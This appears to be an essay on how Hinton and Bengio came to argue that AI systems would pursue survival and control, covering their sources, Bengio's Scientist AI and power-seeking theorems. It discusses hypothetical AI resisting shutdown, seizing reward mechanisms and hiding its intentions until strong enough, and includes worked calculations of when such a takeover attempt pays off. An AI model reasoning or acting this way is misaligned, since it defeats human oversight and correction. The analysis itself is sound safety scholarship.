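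He had put it differently in an interview that MIT Technology Review published the day before. He said that getting more energy "almost always helps in biology", so robots might reroute all the electricity to their own chips, and that making more copies of themselves would be another great subgoal. *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk* (Sotala, 2023) reproduces the passage.

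The comparison with biology is weaker than the argument he gave the next day. Animals breed because selection favoured ancestors that did, not as a means to some other goal. But a machine could have an instrumental reason to copy itself. Hinton described one at EmTech, saying that ten thousand copies of a model can each study different data and share what they learn with all the others.

In 2023 Hinton did not think that machines could plan well enough to be dangerous. The chess program AlphaZero can judge a position, suggest sensible moves, and look ahead by working through possible moves and replies. Hinton compared chatbots to a version of AlphaZero that can't look ahead but still plays a decent game. "But that will come," he said of internal reasoning. Sixteen months later, OpenAI released a model that reasons at length before it answers.

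Hinton put this most clearly in a New Yorker profile that November, Rothman's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (2023). He said that an effective system has to be able to create its own subgoals, and that there is "a very general subgoal that helps with almost all goals: get more control". He thought nobody knew how to prevent machines from ever wanting it. He added that control need not be physical, since Donald Trump could invade the Capitol with words.

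LeCun, who had once worked under Hinton, repeated his 2019 point about testosterone in the same profile. That point doesn't address Hinton's argument, because Hinton never claimed that intelligence brings a desire to dominate. LeCun also expected it to be "relatively easy" to design machines whose objectives align with ours. This does bear on the argument, because it would make the first step safe.

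In August 2025 Hinton added survival as a subgoal. At Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas, he said that smart AI systems would quickly develop the subgoals of staying alive and getting more control.

He told The Atlantic much the same in September 2026. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports that Hinton expected an AI to protect its own survival so it could carry out its mission. Even a very benevolent superintelligence would often take control from people, he said, "because that's the way to get stuff done". This is a strong form of the claim because it doesn't depend on anyone giving the machine a bad goal.

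### Starting from control instead of the off switch

Russell's coffee robot example starts from the threat that someone may switch the robot off, whereas Hinton usually starts from what a machine could gain by having more control. In both the EmTech talk and the New Yorker profile, he makes the argument without mentioning shutdown. The two starting points are related, because a machine that is off controls nothing. But Hinton's claim is more ambitious, because staying on is necessary for nearly every goal, while more control is merely useful and takes time to gain that the machine could have spent on the job.

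A simple calculation shows when gaining more control is worth the effort. Suppose a machine has a series of equally long tasks, and its goal is to complete as many as it can. It currently succeeds at 90% of them. If it first spent the time two tasks would take on gaining more control, for instance by getting into extra computers, it would succeed at 99% of the rest.

| Tasks ahead | Expected successes if it starts work at once | Expected successes if it gains control first | Better option |
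|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.0 | 7.9 | Start work |
| 22 | 19.8 | 19.8 | No difference |
| 100 | 90.0 | 97.0 | Gain control |

In general, if gaining control takes as long as *T* tasks and raises the success rate from *q* to *q*′, gaining it first is better when the number of tasks is greater than *Tq*′/(*q*′ − *q*). This threshold is lower when the tasks are harder to do without control. If control takes as long as two tasks and would raise the success rate from 30% to 90%, the machine should gain it first when it has at least four tasks ahead.

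So control can help with almost any goal and still not be worth getting for most small jobs. A machine whose only goal is to finish today's errand will usually just do the errand. The calculation also leaves out the chance that people will notice and stop the machine, which makes seeking control less worthwhile, as retaliation did for the coffee robot.

A trip for coffee is a single known task, but the machine in this example doesn't need to know what its tasks will be. If it expects a hundred unknown requests and its goal is to fulfill them, it can infer that extra computers will help with most of them. Bostrom's thesis compares many agents with different final goals, but here the same reasoning applies to one general-purpose assistant, the kind of machine AI companies sell.

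Hinton's view of digital minds may also explain why he pays less attention to the off switch, though he doesn't give it as his reason. At EmTech he called them immortal, because when hardware dies, anyone who has stored the network's connection strengths can run the same intelligence on another computer. Bostrom had noted that such a software agent might not care about losing any particular copy. It would still care whether its copies could get anything done.

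### Hinton's other reasons for worry

Hinton mixes the subgoal argument with several others, and most of them are not instrumental convergence.

Hinton has argued that designers will want their agents to protect themselves, which is plausible because an agent that any attacker can disable is of little use to its owner. But self-preservation would then come from the designer, as it does in a robot vacuum that returns to its dock.

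Hinton has also argued that if several superintelligent systems compete for computing power, the one that gets the most will become the smartest, and systems with even a slight tendency to preserve themselves will outlast the others. This kind of selection would work even on systems that never reasoned about why resources are useful, although a system that did would have an advantage.

Hinton's oldest argument is that there are very few examples of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. He made it to CNN in May 2023 and again at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, quotes him comparing human supervision of AI to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult", except that the difference in intelligence could be much greater.

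This argument is about ability and doesn't explain why a machine would want control, which is also missing from Turing's 1951 prediction. The animals in the examples from nature already have motives, since every clever animal evolved to look after itself. The pattern is also less clear among people than Hinton suggests, because managers often direct cleverer employees with the help of contracts, salaries and courts. Hinton could answer that these arrangements work only because the difference in intelligence is small, and that a much cleverer party would get around them. He told the EmTech audience to imagine a two-year-old making rules for what his father may do.

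The subgoal argument explains why a machine would want control, which this comparison does not. The comparison explains why that motive would matter, since a machine that wanted control but was no cleverer than its supervisors would only be a nuisance. Without the motive, even a far cleverer machine would leave them in charge.

In the Atlantic interview, Hinton also imagined telling an AI to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. In his example, a moderately intelligent AI would conclude that the best way is to get rid of people. This resembles instrumental convergence but isn't a case of it, because the conclusion follows from one particular goal. Many other goals would give the opposite result. A machine told to sell more coffee, for example, needs its customers alive. The danger in Hinton's example is a badly chosen purpose, which Wiener wrote about in 1960.

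Hinton then said that a really smart AI would work out that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world, and would see that they didn't mean for it to kill them. He therefore partly accepted the argument of the blog post *Fetch The Coffee!* but, like the post's critic, he distinguished between understanding what people want and pursuing it. He said current systems may understand what people want, but "their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them".

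For Hinton, whether greater intelligence makes an AI more dangerous depends on its final goal. *Godfather of AI* (Egan, 2026) reports his view that AI will become harder to control as it gets smarter. But he told The Atlantic that a more intelligent AI might make us safer if its main concern were our well-being.

None of these arguments includes an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, and Hinton's statements on the question are hard to compare. The headline of an October El País interview, *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (Alpañés, 2026), quotes him as putting the chance that AI "will destroy us" at 1%. A month later, in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, Kennedy (2026) asked him whether AI might exterminate mankind, and Hinton answered that there was "a significant chance". A 1% chance of extinction could reasonably count as significant,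 so he may not have changed his mind.

### Machines with maternal instincts

At the Ai4 conference in 2025, Hinton said that trying to keep AI submissive would fail because much smarter systems would find ways around any restriction. He proposed giving them "maternal instincts" instead, so that they would care about people even once they were more powerful than us. He said that a mother controlled by her baby is the only model we have of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one.

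The proposal keeps the subgoal argument but changes the final goal it starts from. A machine whose final goal is people's welfare would still have reasons to survive and gain control, but it would do both for our benefit, as Asimov's Machines do.

Hinton's proposal works only if care for people is a final goal that outranks the machine's other goals. If the machine cared for people only because it needed them to run the power stations, it would stop once robots could do that job. The care must also last, and Hinton argued at Ai4 that most superintelligent mothers would not want to get rid of their maternal instinct, because they would not want us to die. This is Omohundro's drive to protect one's goals from modification, which usually appears in lists of dangers, but Hinton was counting on it to guard against the other convergent goals.

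He has since sounded less confident. EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*, relaying the Spanish news agency EFE, reports that he questioned whether a protective drive could last in systems able to change their own code when he spoke in October 2026 at Starmus, a science festival in Tenerife. Goal preservation also works against us if the first attempt goes slightly wrong, because a machine that cared about something close to human welfare, such as keeping people calm, would protect that goal as firmly as the intended one.

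The main objection is that nobody knows how to give a machine such a goal. Hinton admitted at Ai4 that he didn't know how to do it technically. The only working example is in human beings, where evolution produced it over a very long time, since babies whose mothers neglected them tended to die. Hinton had pointed out at EmTech that machines have no such evolutionary history.

The usual substitute is to train a model on people's ratings of its answers. According to Field, Hinton said in Toronto that this isn't enough, because producing answers people like "is not the same as ensuring that it is pursuing goals we intended". A model trained this way might talk like a devoted mother because people rate such talk highly. Engineers who could tell devoted talk from real devotion, and could reliably produce real devotion, would already have solved the problem that maternal instincts are supposed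 to solve.

Others dislike the goal itself. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford who spoke at the same conference, called maternal instincts the wrong way to frame the issue and asked for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Her complaint points to an ambiguity in Hinton's example. A baby controls its mother in the sense that she gets up when it cries, but it doesn't decide what it eats, when it goes to bed or where the family lives. If control means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, the mother has nearly all of it, and the example shows a less intelligent being that is safe in another's care rather than in control.

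Russell's uncertain machine would leave people with more say than a machine that treated them as a mother treats her baby. A good mother is fairly sure what her baby needs and often overrules it, like the confident robot in the off-switch game.

### The conversation with Bostrom

Hinton had compared AI to a mother ten years before Ai4. In 2015 he gave the keynote at a Royal Society meeting on machine learning in London, where Bostrom also spoke. Khatchadourian, who was following Bostrom for a New Yorker profile, found them chatting as the conference was ending.

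Hinton told Bostrom that he expected AI "no sooner than 2070" and that he was in the camp that is hopeless. When Bostrom asked whether AI would not be a cause for good, Hinton said that political systems would use it to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why, in that case, he was doing the research, and Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

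Khatchadourian then asked Hinton whether people could control an AI. Hinton said that was like asking whether a child can control his parents. It can happen with a baby and a mother because of "biological hardwiring", he said, but less intelligent things do not have a good track record of controlling more intelligent ones. Another scientist interrupted before he could elaborate.

Hinton had therefore thought of two of his later themes by 2015, the poor record of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones and the exception for mothers. In the exchange as Khatchadourian printed it, Hinton was pessimistic about governments, and neither man mentioned the subgoal argument or what goals a machine might have. Bostrom had avoided existential risk in his speech earlier that day, so Hinton may not have heard the argument there either. But he had met the person best known for it, a year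 after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out and became a bestseller.

### What changed Hinton's mind in 2023

In an interview with Rothman for The New Yorker's podcast, Hinton called himself "a kind of latecomer to worrying about the risks." He explained that he had very recently concluded that digital intelligences might already be as good as us, and could share knowledge much better.

At EmTech, Hinton said that large language models had about a trillion connections, compared with a hundred trillion in a human brain, yet seemed to know perhaps a thousand times as much as any one person. He inferred that their method of learning might be better than the brain's. He said they can also share what they learn by copying connection strengths, whereas teaching someone quantum mechanics would be long and painful for him. He had previously thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50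 years away or more, in line with the date he gave Bostrom.

These reasons concern what machines can do and how soon. They explain why a danger that Hinton had thought remote began to seem urgent, but not where he got the idea that a machine would seek control. He could have changed his mind in this way whether he had known the subgoal argument for years and considered the problem distant, or had first thought of it that spring.

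Hinton named no source for the argument at EmTech, and the podcast's published summary doesn't give one. He may well have named one in another of his many interviews. He did say at EmTech that a colleague, whom he didn't name, had urged him to speak out because people were "blind to this danger". He described the man as a former junior professor, by then "middle ranked", of whom he thought very highly. So at least one academic who took the danger seriously had discussed it with Hinton before he went public, but whether they discussed subgoals is unknown.

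Hinton also had many other chances to hear the argument. LeCun had known it since at least 2017 and Bengio since at least 2019, and Hinton had worked with both for decades. His former student Ilya Sutskever had co-founded OpenAI, which said from early on that part of its purpose was to make advanced AI safe. Bengio has said that he and Hinton reached their views separately, but they could still have drawn on a common source. Hinton certainly knew the film *2001*. When his interviewer at EmTech talked of running into the street to unplug computers, he answered, "I'm afraid we can't do that," and the interviewer told him he sounded like HAL.

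### How much of the argument is his own?

The details of Hinton's version don't show where he got it. He says "subgoal" where Bostrom says "instrumental", but AI researchers have used "subgoal" since the 1950s, and both Minsky and Yudkowsky used it when they made the argument. He told his Toronto audience that "being intelligent and wanting what we want [are] two very different things". This resembles the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom had defended earlier in *The Superintelligent Will* and which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. But LeCun believes something similar, and the subgoal argument depends on it, so Hinton didn't necessarily get it from Bostrom.

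The carbon dioxide story is a better clue to Hinton's source, because the argument doesn't require it. By 2019 Russell was using much the same story, in which an AI decides that the easiest way to restore the atmosphere is to get rid of human beings. Hinton may have taken it from him, but the climate is an obvious choice for anyone who needs an example of a worthy goal that could go wrong. Even if Hinton borrowed the example in 2026, that would not show where he had learned the reasoning in 2023.

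There is also a little evidence that Hinton could have reached the idea on his own. He told Rothman about a robot arm he saw in 1973 that had to build a toy car from blocks. Its cameras could recognise the blocks only when they were separated, so when they were in a pile, it bashed them across the table. The machine changed its surroundings to make its task easier, which is a simple case of seeking control as a means to an end. But Hinton told the story to show that machines can have something like feelings, and he drew no conclusion about subgoals from it.

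Hinton doesn't name his sources, but he may still have had some. His contact with Bostrom and others who knew the argument makes "separate derivation" too generous a grade. "Own route after exposure" would require signs of his own premises, and the subgoal argument has few. Each time, he supports it in a sentence or two with the reason Omohundro and Bostrom had already given, that control helps with other goals. The most likely grade is therefore "restatement", though with much less confidence than for Russell, who credited his sources. An early lecture or letter in which he worked out the argument, or a plain account of how he came to it, could change the grade.

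The maternal-instinct proposal deserves a separate grade, since its central comparison goes back to a remark Hinton himself made in 2015. His judgement is also independent evidence on the second step of his argument, whether neural networks will be able to form and pursue subgoals well. Few people know more about what such networks can learn, and he reached his present view after expecting the opposite for decades.

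## Why does Yoshua Bengio expect machines to preserve themselves?

Yoshua Bengio expects machines to preserve themselves mainly because staying switched on helps with almost any goal. He has also warned about machines that take control of their own rewards, people who deliberately build human-like machines, and competition that favours autonomous systems. Bengio is a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun. He has said far more than Hinton about where he came across the argument.

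### The 2023 post

Bengio set out his case in a May 2023 blog post, *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, as a series of numbered definitions, hypotheses and claims. He argued that if brains are biological machines, computers could in principle learn as well as people do. They would then overtake us, because copies of a program can pool what they learn and a computer can read far more than any person. Researchers already know how to train machines to pursue goals, so somebody could build a superintelligent machine that does so. Unless its goals guaranteed people's safety, it could do catastrophic harm.

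Bengio covered instrumental convergence in one sentence, in a note to a definition. He said that the subgoal of understanding and controlling the environment "naturally arises" because it gives an agent a better chance of achieving many of its goals. He didn't derive this any further, and he didn't include survival as a subgoal. Just before that, he had mentioned survival as a possible main goal, like that of genes in evolution, and called a machine with that goal the most dangerous case.

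Survival comes into the post in three other ways:

- A machine might discover how to cheat to get its reward, and then do anything to keep the reward coming.
- People might build machines in their own image. Evolution gave every animal a strong survival instinct, and designers who copy us closely could copy that too.
- Companies and armies compete, and people keep and share the systems that work best. Bengio expected this to favour more autonomous machines.

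Of the three, only the reward route involves instrumental reasoning, because the machine survives in order to go on collecting reward.

Bengio didn't think the danger depended on instrumental goals. His simplest scenario was that someone who wants to destroy humanity builds a machine and tells it to do so. Later in 2023, Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, asked readers to estimate four probabilities:

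- A: within ten years, people will know how to build superhuman AI at a price that a midsize company can afford.
- B: someone will then deliberately give it a catastrophic goal.
- C: someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example with subgoals of its own.
- D: existing defences will protect us anyway.

The risk of catastrophe is then roughly:

*P*<sub>A</sub> × [1 − (1 − *P*<sub>B</sub>)(1 − *P*<sub>C</sub>)] × (1 − *P*<sub>D</sub>)

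Instrumental convergence mainly affects C, so the argument matters most to people who don't expect anyone to misuse the technology on purpose (B). Suppose that A, C and D are each 50% likely. If B is 90% likely, ruling out C would reduce the risk only from 23.8% to 22.5%. If B is 10% likely, ruling out C would reduce the risk from 13.8% to 2.5%.

That autumn, Bengio told the journalist Garrison Lovely that a small minority of people want machines with their own interests and self-preservation (*Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, Obsolete). Because of these people, he said, the danger could arise without "all the complicated arguments" about alignment.

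### How a machine might seize its reward

Reinforcement learning gives a machine a numerical reward for what it does and makes behaviour that earned a high reward more likely. The reward is supposed to reflect what people want, and a machine that gets the reward without doing what they want is "wireheading". The name comes from experiments in which an animal with a wire in its brain learns to press a lever for pleasure. Bengio noted that the animal eventually dies because it stops eating and drinking.

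That animal does the opposite of preserving itself, because it doesn't foresee that its pleasure will end when it starves. A machine that could plan would foresee the equivalent. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, worked through its reasoning:

1. During training, a computer stores each reward as a number in its memory.
2. The machine learns enough about computers to realise that every past success put a high number in that place.
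3. It concludes that it could write the highest possible number there itself, at every moment, whether or not it did what people asked.
4. People would stop this if they noticed, so the machine needs to prevent them from switching it off. It also needs electricity and spare parts, which may require control over much of the economy.
5. Until it is strong enough to succeed, it behaves well and hides its intentions.

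They compare the machine to a bear cub that does tricks for fish. Once grown, the bear realises it can simply take the fish from the trainer's hands.

A machine whose goal is reward is harder to make safe than one whose goal is to fetch coffee. LeCun pointed out that a coffee robot has no more reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. But a machine whose goal is reward always has a reason to protect itself, because its reward could drop later. LeCun also wanted safeguards in the machine's objective, such as a penalty for harming people. If the penalty is only a lower number in the memory that stores the reward, a machine that controls that memory can erase it.

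Omohundro had predicted in 2008 that advanced systems would protect themselves against this kind of cheating. He and Bengio reached different conclusions about cheating because they had different final goals in mind, but both goals give a machine a reason to stay on. A false record of a delivery is useless to a machine whose goal is for people to have coffee, but it is as good as a true one to a machine whose goal is a high recorded score.

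A calculation shows why the reward-seeking machine might wait. Suppose it earns 80% of the maximum reward by doing as people ask. If it succeeds in seizing the reward mechanism, it earns the maximum at every step from then on, but if it fails, people switch it off and it earns nothing more. Its chance of success is 30% now and will be 95% in 100 steps. A reward loses 0.1% of its value with each step of delay.

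| Plan | Expected share of the greatest possible total reward |
|---|---|
| Do as people ask forever | 80% |
| Try to seize the reward now | 30% |
| Do as people ask for 100 steps, then try | 94% |

In this model, trying is better than never trying if the chance of success exceeds the share of the maximum reward that the machine earns honestly. A machine that earned 99% of the maximum honestly would need a better than 99% chance of success. If it learned that its developers were about to replace it, it would have almost no honest reward to lose, and even a poor chance would be worth taking. Bengio and colleagues likewise warn that a machine facing replacement might act without being sure its plan would work.

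All this assumes that the machine's goal is to maximise reward. Michael Cohen, one of Bengio's co-authors, showed with two colleagues in 2022 that, under fairly mild assumptions, tampering is the best way to maximise long-term reward. But that result describes the best plan for a machine with that goal, and training may produce a machine with a different one.

Bengio and colleagues give an example of this. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game and rewarded it only when it got the coin, which was usually at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level. An agent whose goal is to reach the end of the level would gain nothing from a high reward value in memory. It might still avoid shutdown, but only because, like the coffee robot, it can't achieve its goal if it is switched off.

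Bengio and his co-authors answer that a more intelligent machine would identify the number in memory as the deeper reason for all its past successes. It probably would, but understanding how training works doesn't make a machine pursue the number. So the reward route is a serious possibility for machines that learn to value reward, but it doesn't show that most trained machines would learn to.

### How the argument grew

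Bengio added survival to his list of instrumental goals later in 2023. In his FAQ, he asked why superhuman machines would have survival instincts when we could simply program them as tools. He answered that, "as discussed in the AI safety literature", self-preservation may emerge as a convergent instrumental goal, along with gaining power and knowledge.

By 2025, Bengio's main explanation had become that self-preservation helps with almost any other goal. He and his colleagues called this the "principal reason" they expected it, and they cited Omohundro. They also argued that it could lead to conflict, because people can switch the machine off. Its survival is most secure if it no longer needs them and can stop them from interfering, and while it is weaker than they are, it does better to hide its goals.

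Waser had objected that cooperation is a convergent goal too. Bengio and his co-authors accept that people and machines might make deals that benefit both, but expect such deals to last only while neither side can be sure of winning a fight. Two nuclear powers can stay at peace because each knows that the other could destroy its country. A machine that was certain of winning would not have that reason to keep its side of a deal. The argument that self-preservation leads to catastrophe therefore also depends on the machine being much more powerful than its opponents.

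The 2025 paper also gives more weight to imitation. A language model learns by predicting human writing, and the people who wrote it had goals, including staying alive. The model may reproduce those goals without reasoning about what would help it. With imitation added, Bengio had used all four of the usual reasons to expect a machine to protect itself: instrumental reasoning, design, selection and imitation.

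Bengio returned to the subject on 11 September 2026 in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, after several months in which AI agents had broken out of their restrictions. He argued that these systems may pursue survival, even though nobody gives them that goal, along with knowledge and control, because all three are "stepping stones toward almost any other goal". He thought that imitation might reinforce these goals. He wrote that a system "seeks" something in the sense that a plant seeks sunlight, and that his argument does not require machines to have experiences.

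Bengio's claims have come to cover more goals. In May 2023 he said that control helps an agent achieve "many of its goals". According to the summary of the 2025 paper, dangerous instrumental goals are likely to emerge "no matter the initial goal". This overstates the claim, as Russell's "any goal whatsoever" did, and the wording elsewhere in the paper is "almost any".

### A machine with no goals

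Russell wants to make machines unsure of their goals, and Hinton wants to give them the goal of caring for people. Bengio wants to build a machine that has no goals. In the May 2023 post, he wrote that the safest AI he could imagine would have "no agency at all", only a scientific understanding of the world. He later named this proposal Scientist AI.

Bengio and colleagues argue that a machine is dangerous in the way they fear only if it has intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and goals, meaning that it prefers some outcomes to others. Taking away any one of the three should remove most of the danger. A fully conscious but completely paralysed person has intelligence and goals but can't act on them. A chess program has a goal because it prefers winning to losing, whereas a program that only estimates who will win doesn't need to prefer either result. Scientist AI would have no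 goals and could do very little except answer questions.

It has two parts. One proposes explanations for the data and judges how probable each is. The other uses those explanations to estimate how likely an answer to a question is to be true. If the question is consistent, there is only one correct probability, so a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer for that answer's effects. It would also start afresh with each question, without the memory it would need to pursue a long-term plan.

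Designers would label most training text as something that somebody said, to keep Scientist AI from imitating people. If the training data included a story in which a robot begs people not to switch it off, an ordinary language model would learn to write such pleas, while Scientist AI would record that an author wrote one and look for the best explanation of why.

Bengio and his co-authors also want to use Scientist AI to check AI agents. When an agent proposed an action, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and a separate rule would block the action if that probability was too high. This would let people use agents without trusting their goals.

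The design addresses instrumental reasoning, reward seizure and imitation, but it can't stop people from deliberately building a machine to preserve itself, or companies from competing to build autonomous ones. Someone could even turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what a machine with a certain goal would do next and having another program carry out the answers. Bengio pointed out in 2023 that Auto-GPT already used ChatGPT this way. He therefore thinks regulation and international treaties are also necessary.

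### Would a predictor rig its forecasts?

But accurate prediction looks like a goal too. If almost any goal gives a machine a reason to survive and gain control, a machine whose goal is accurate prediction should also resist shutdown. It might even change the world to make events easier to predict.

Suppose a machine forecasts coin tosses. A standard penalty for each forecast is −log<sub>2</sub> of the probability it gave to the actual result. With a fair coin, the machine does best by saying 50% every time, for a penalty of 1 bit per toss. If it could secretly replace the coin with one that always lands heads, it could give heads a probability of 100% and get no penalty. A machine that acted to minimize its future penalties would have a reason to swap the coin, and to stop anyone from swapping it back.

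Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) raise this objection themselves in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They reply that a system trained to predict accurately need not have any goals about what happens in the world. Their system learns from a fixed set of data. If the data records 1,000 past coin tosses, half of them heads, the best forecast is a 50% chance of heads, and swapping the coin later cannot improve the system's score on those tosses. The developers must never reward, select or adjust the system because of what its forecasts cause after they release it. The paper calls this "consequence-invariant" training.

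The reply removes the main reason for training to favour a predictor that manipulates the world. One might still arise by accident, and Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on how likely that is:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of performance on the training objective, among the predictors that training might start with. *C* is the most that training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

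The theorem doesn't give values for *R* and *C* in a real system. Bengio and his co-authors argue that *R* is tiny because a harmful scheme would require many wrong answers that fit together, and that *C* is small because training never rewards the scheme. Both arguments are plausible, but somebody would have to test them on a real system. The theorem also doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or agents that people build around the predictor.

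The training rule could also be hard to follow in business. A company might offer customers two predictors and keep the one whose forecasts more often came true. The paper forbids this kind of selection, which would also favour a predictor that made its own forecasts come true, but a company might see it as ordinary quality control. The reply still answers the objection in principle, because it explains how a system could become good at predicting without having any preference about what happens in the future.

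### Where Bengio met the argument

Bengio told Obsolete in 2023 that he first came across the idea of existential risk from AI "about a decade ago". He knew some communities had been thinking about it for at least fifteen years before that. Around the same time, he supervised David Krueger's master's degree, and Krueger was already very concerned about the subject. Bengio said he didn't pay much attention because he thought dangerous AI was a long way off. If someone had asked him then about machines smarter than us, he might have said people would simply build them to do what we want.

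Bengio reviewed a preprint of Russell's *Human Compatible* in 2019. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalled that he understood Russell's arguments intellectually but had not fully taken in what they meant for him and his career. At the time, he still thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away. That September, he summarised the dispute between Russell and LeCun.

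ChatGPT changed Bengio's mind about how soon human-level AI might arrive. When it came out in November 2022, he first looked for its failures, but within a month or two its command of language had impressed him. He had spent more than two years on a method that might give neural networks the deliberate reasoning they lacked, so he had particular reason to think that gap could close. He now expected human-level AI in 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. In March 2023 he signed an open letter urging caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4, and as his concern grew he began to read more about AI safety.

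Some of that reading appears in the May 2023 post. Of its nine references, five are to people who write about AI safety:

| Author | What Bengio cites the work for |
|---|---|
| Stuart Armstrong, with a co-author | AI that answers questions without being an agent |
| Roman Yampolskiy | Wireheading |
| Nick Bostrom | Mass surveillance as a way to prevent catastrophe, which Bengio rejects |
| Stuart Russell | The unsolved problem of giving machines the right goals |
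| Dan Hendrycks | Selection among competing systems |

The list shows that Bengio had sources for wireheading and selection, and that others had already proposed machines without goals. His sentence about control has no reference, so the list doesn't show where he got it. The Bostrom work on the list is a later paper on dangerous technologies, not *The Superintelligent Will*. But Bengio credited the idea to the AI safety literature in his FAQ, and the later papers cite Omohundro and Bostrom for it.

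Bengio's examples also suggest borrowing. One, a machine that turns most of the planet into a computer, comes from the safety literature and closely resembles the Riemann example credited to Minsky. In another, an AI tries to fix the climate by releasing a virus that kills much of humanity. Russell had told a similar story by 2019, and Hinton told another in 2026.

Long after he was Bengio's student, Krueger commented on a draft of the May post, and the 2025 paper credits him and the physicist Max Tegmark with the framework behind its account of what makes an agent dangerous. So the idea of making AI safe by removing one ingredient came partly from the student whose worries Bengio had once set aside. In October 2026, Bengio blamed "motivated reasoning" for his earlier attitude and wondered whether the world would be better off if he and his colleagues had listened to the people who warned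 them.

### What Bengio and Hinton concluded separately

Bengio said in a 2023 TIME profile, *Yoshua Bengio*, that he and Hinton had reached the same conclusion, or very similar ones, "without talking to each other". He said this in late August, after Hinton had commented on a draft of Bengio's May post. Bengio must therefore have meant the conclusions they reached before he spoke out in March and Hinton left Google in May.

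The remark fits the judgement that AI had become an urgent danger, but not the argument for instrumental convergence, which Bengio had known since 2019 at the latest. He told Lovely that his change of mind was like adding one and one. He had already begun to see from Russell's book that nobody knew how to make such machines safe. The only new part in 2023 was his conclusion from ChatGPT that they might arrive within a few years.

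Hinton and Bengio also gave somewhat different reasons for thinking that time was short. Hinton emphasised how much language models knew for their size and how easily they could share that knowledge, while Bengio emphasised their command of language and the shrinking gap in reasoning. Two experts can judge the same chatbots separately. TIME describes Hinton as Bengio's mentor, so their judgements are less independent than those of strangers, but nothing suggests that one simply copied the other.

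Bengio restates an existing argument for instrumental convergence. He learned it from other people, attributed it to the safety literature and cited its best-known authors. His decision to speak out in 2023 added little support for the argument, because he had already accepted it intellectually while he was still comfortable with his work. It did add a leading researcher's judgement that the machines in the argument might soon exist, which he reached despite strong personal reasons to resist it.

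Bengio's work on Scientist AI adds to earlier ideas. Bostrom, Armstrong and others had already discussed machines that only answer questions, but much of that work was about how to contain a superintelligence that might already have goals. Bengio and his colleagues ask how to train a machine so that it never acquires goals.

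## Do the three versions have the same gaps?

Russell, Hinton and Bengio all start from the claim that survival or control would be useful to a machine and conclude that machines will pursue it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents are likely to pursue power.
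- They are likely to pursue so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Thorstad, a philosopher, uses money to explain the difference. More money would help him with many of his goals, and he hopes to receive his salary every month. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Hardly anyone tries to rule the world, partly because most people don't find the idea appealing.

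Russell, Hinton and Bengio all accept the first claim, but they have different machines in mind and emphasise different conclusions.

| | Russell | Hinton | Bengio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of agent | A planner that knows a person might switch it off | A general assistant that creates its own subgoals | A trained system that may value reward or have picked up other goals |
| Is the goal fixed? | Yes, and the machine is certain of it | People supply it, and it can differ from task to task | Not necessarily by its designers, since training may produce a goal nobody chose |
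| Main conclusion | Survival | Control, with survival added in 2025 | Control in 2023, and both since then |
| Strongest wording | The robot will necessarily disable the human | Smart systems will quickly develop these subgoals | Dangerous subgoals are likely whatever the initial goal |

An objection to "almost any goal" may therefore be serious for one version and leave another untouched.

### The share of goals that favour staying on

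Alexander Turner criticised both sides of the 2019 Facebook debate for not asking how common the dangerous cases are, and he worked on that question himself. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) cites Bostrom's 2012 paper and proves a mathematical version of part of his thesis. It uses a Markov decision process, as Russell did for the coffee robot, and represents a goal as a list of rewards, one for each possible state of the world.

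Suppose a machine reaches one end state if it switches off and can choose among three others if it stays on. Suppose also that the four rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero. Each state is then equally likely to have the highest reward, and staying on is best for three quarters of reward functions. If staying on led to 99 end states, it would be best for 99% of reward functions.

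The theorem doesn't require independent draws. Any goal's rewards can be shuffled among the states. For example, rewards of 10, 3, 2 and 1 can go to the four end states in 24 ways. Six of these put the 10 on being off, and the other 18 put it on a state the machine can reach only by staying on. In general, if the futures that one action opens up include a relabelled copy of those that another opens up, at least as many shuffles favour the first action as the second.

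Turner and colleagues define an agent's power as the average value it could obtain from its position across the goals it might have, excluding the reward it is already getting. Suppose each reward is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. An agent that is off has a power of 0.5 because it can collect only one reward. If it is on, it can choose the best of three rewards, which raises its power to 0.75.

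These results depend on two large assumptions. The first is that the machine behaves optimally, so the results describe the best plan for each goal, not what a trained machine will do. The second is that every goal has the same weight as its shuffled versions, as if nobody had chosen it. Turner and a co-author later suggested that large-scale training would produce power-seeking machines for most settings of the reward, but Thorstad (2024) points out in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that this was a conjecture.

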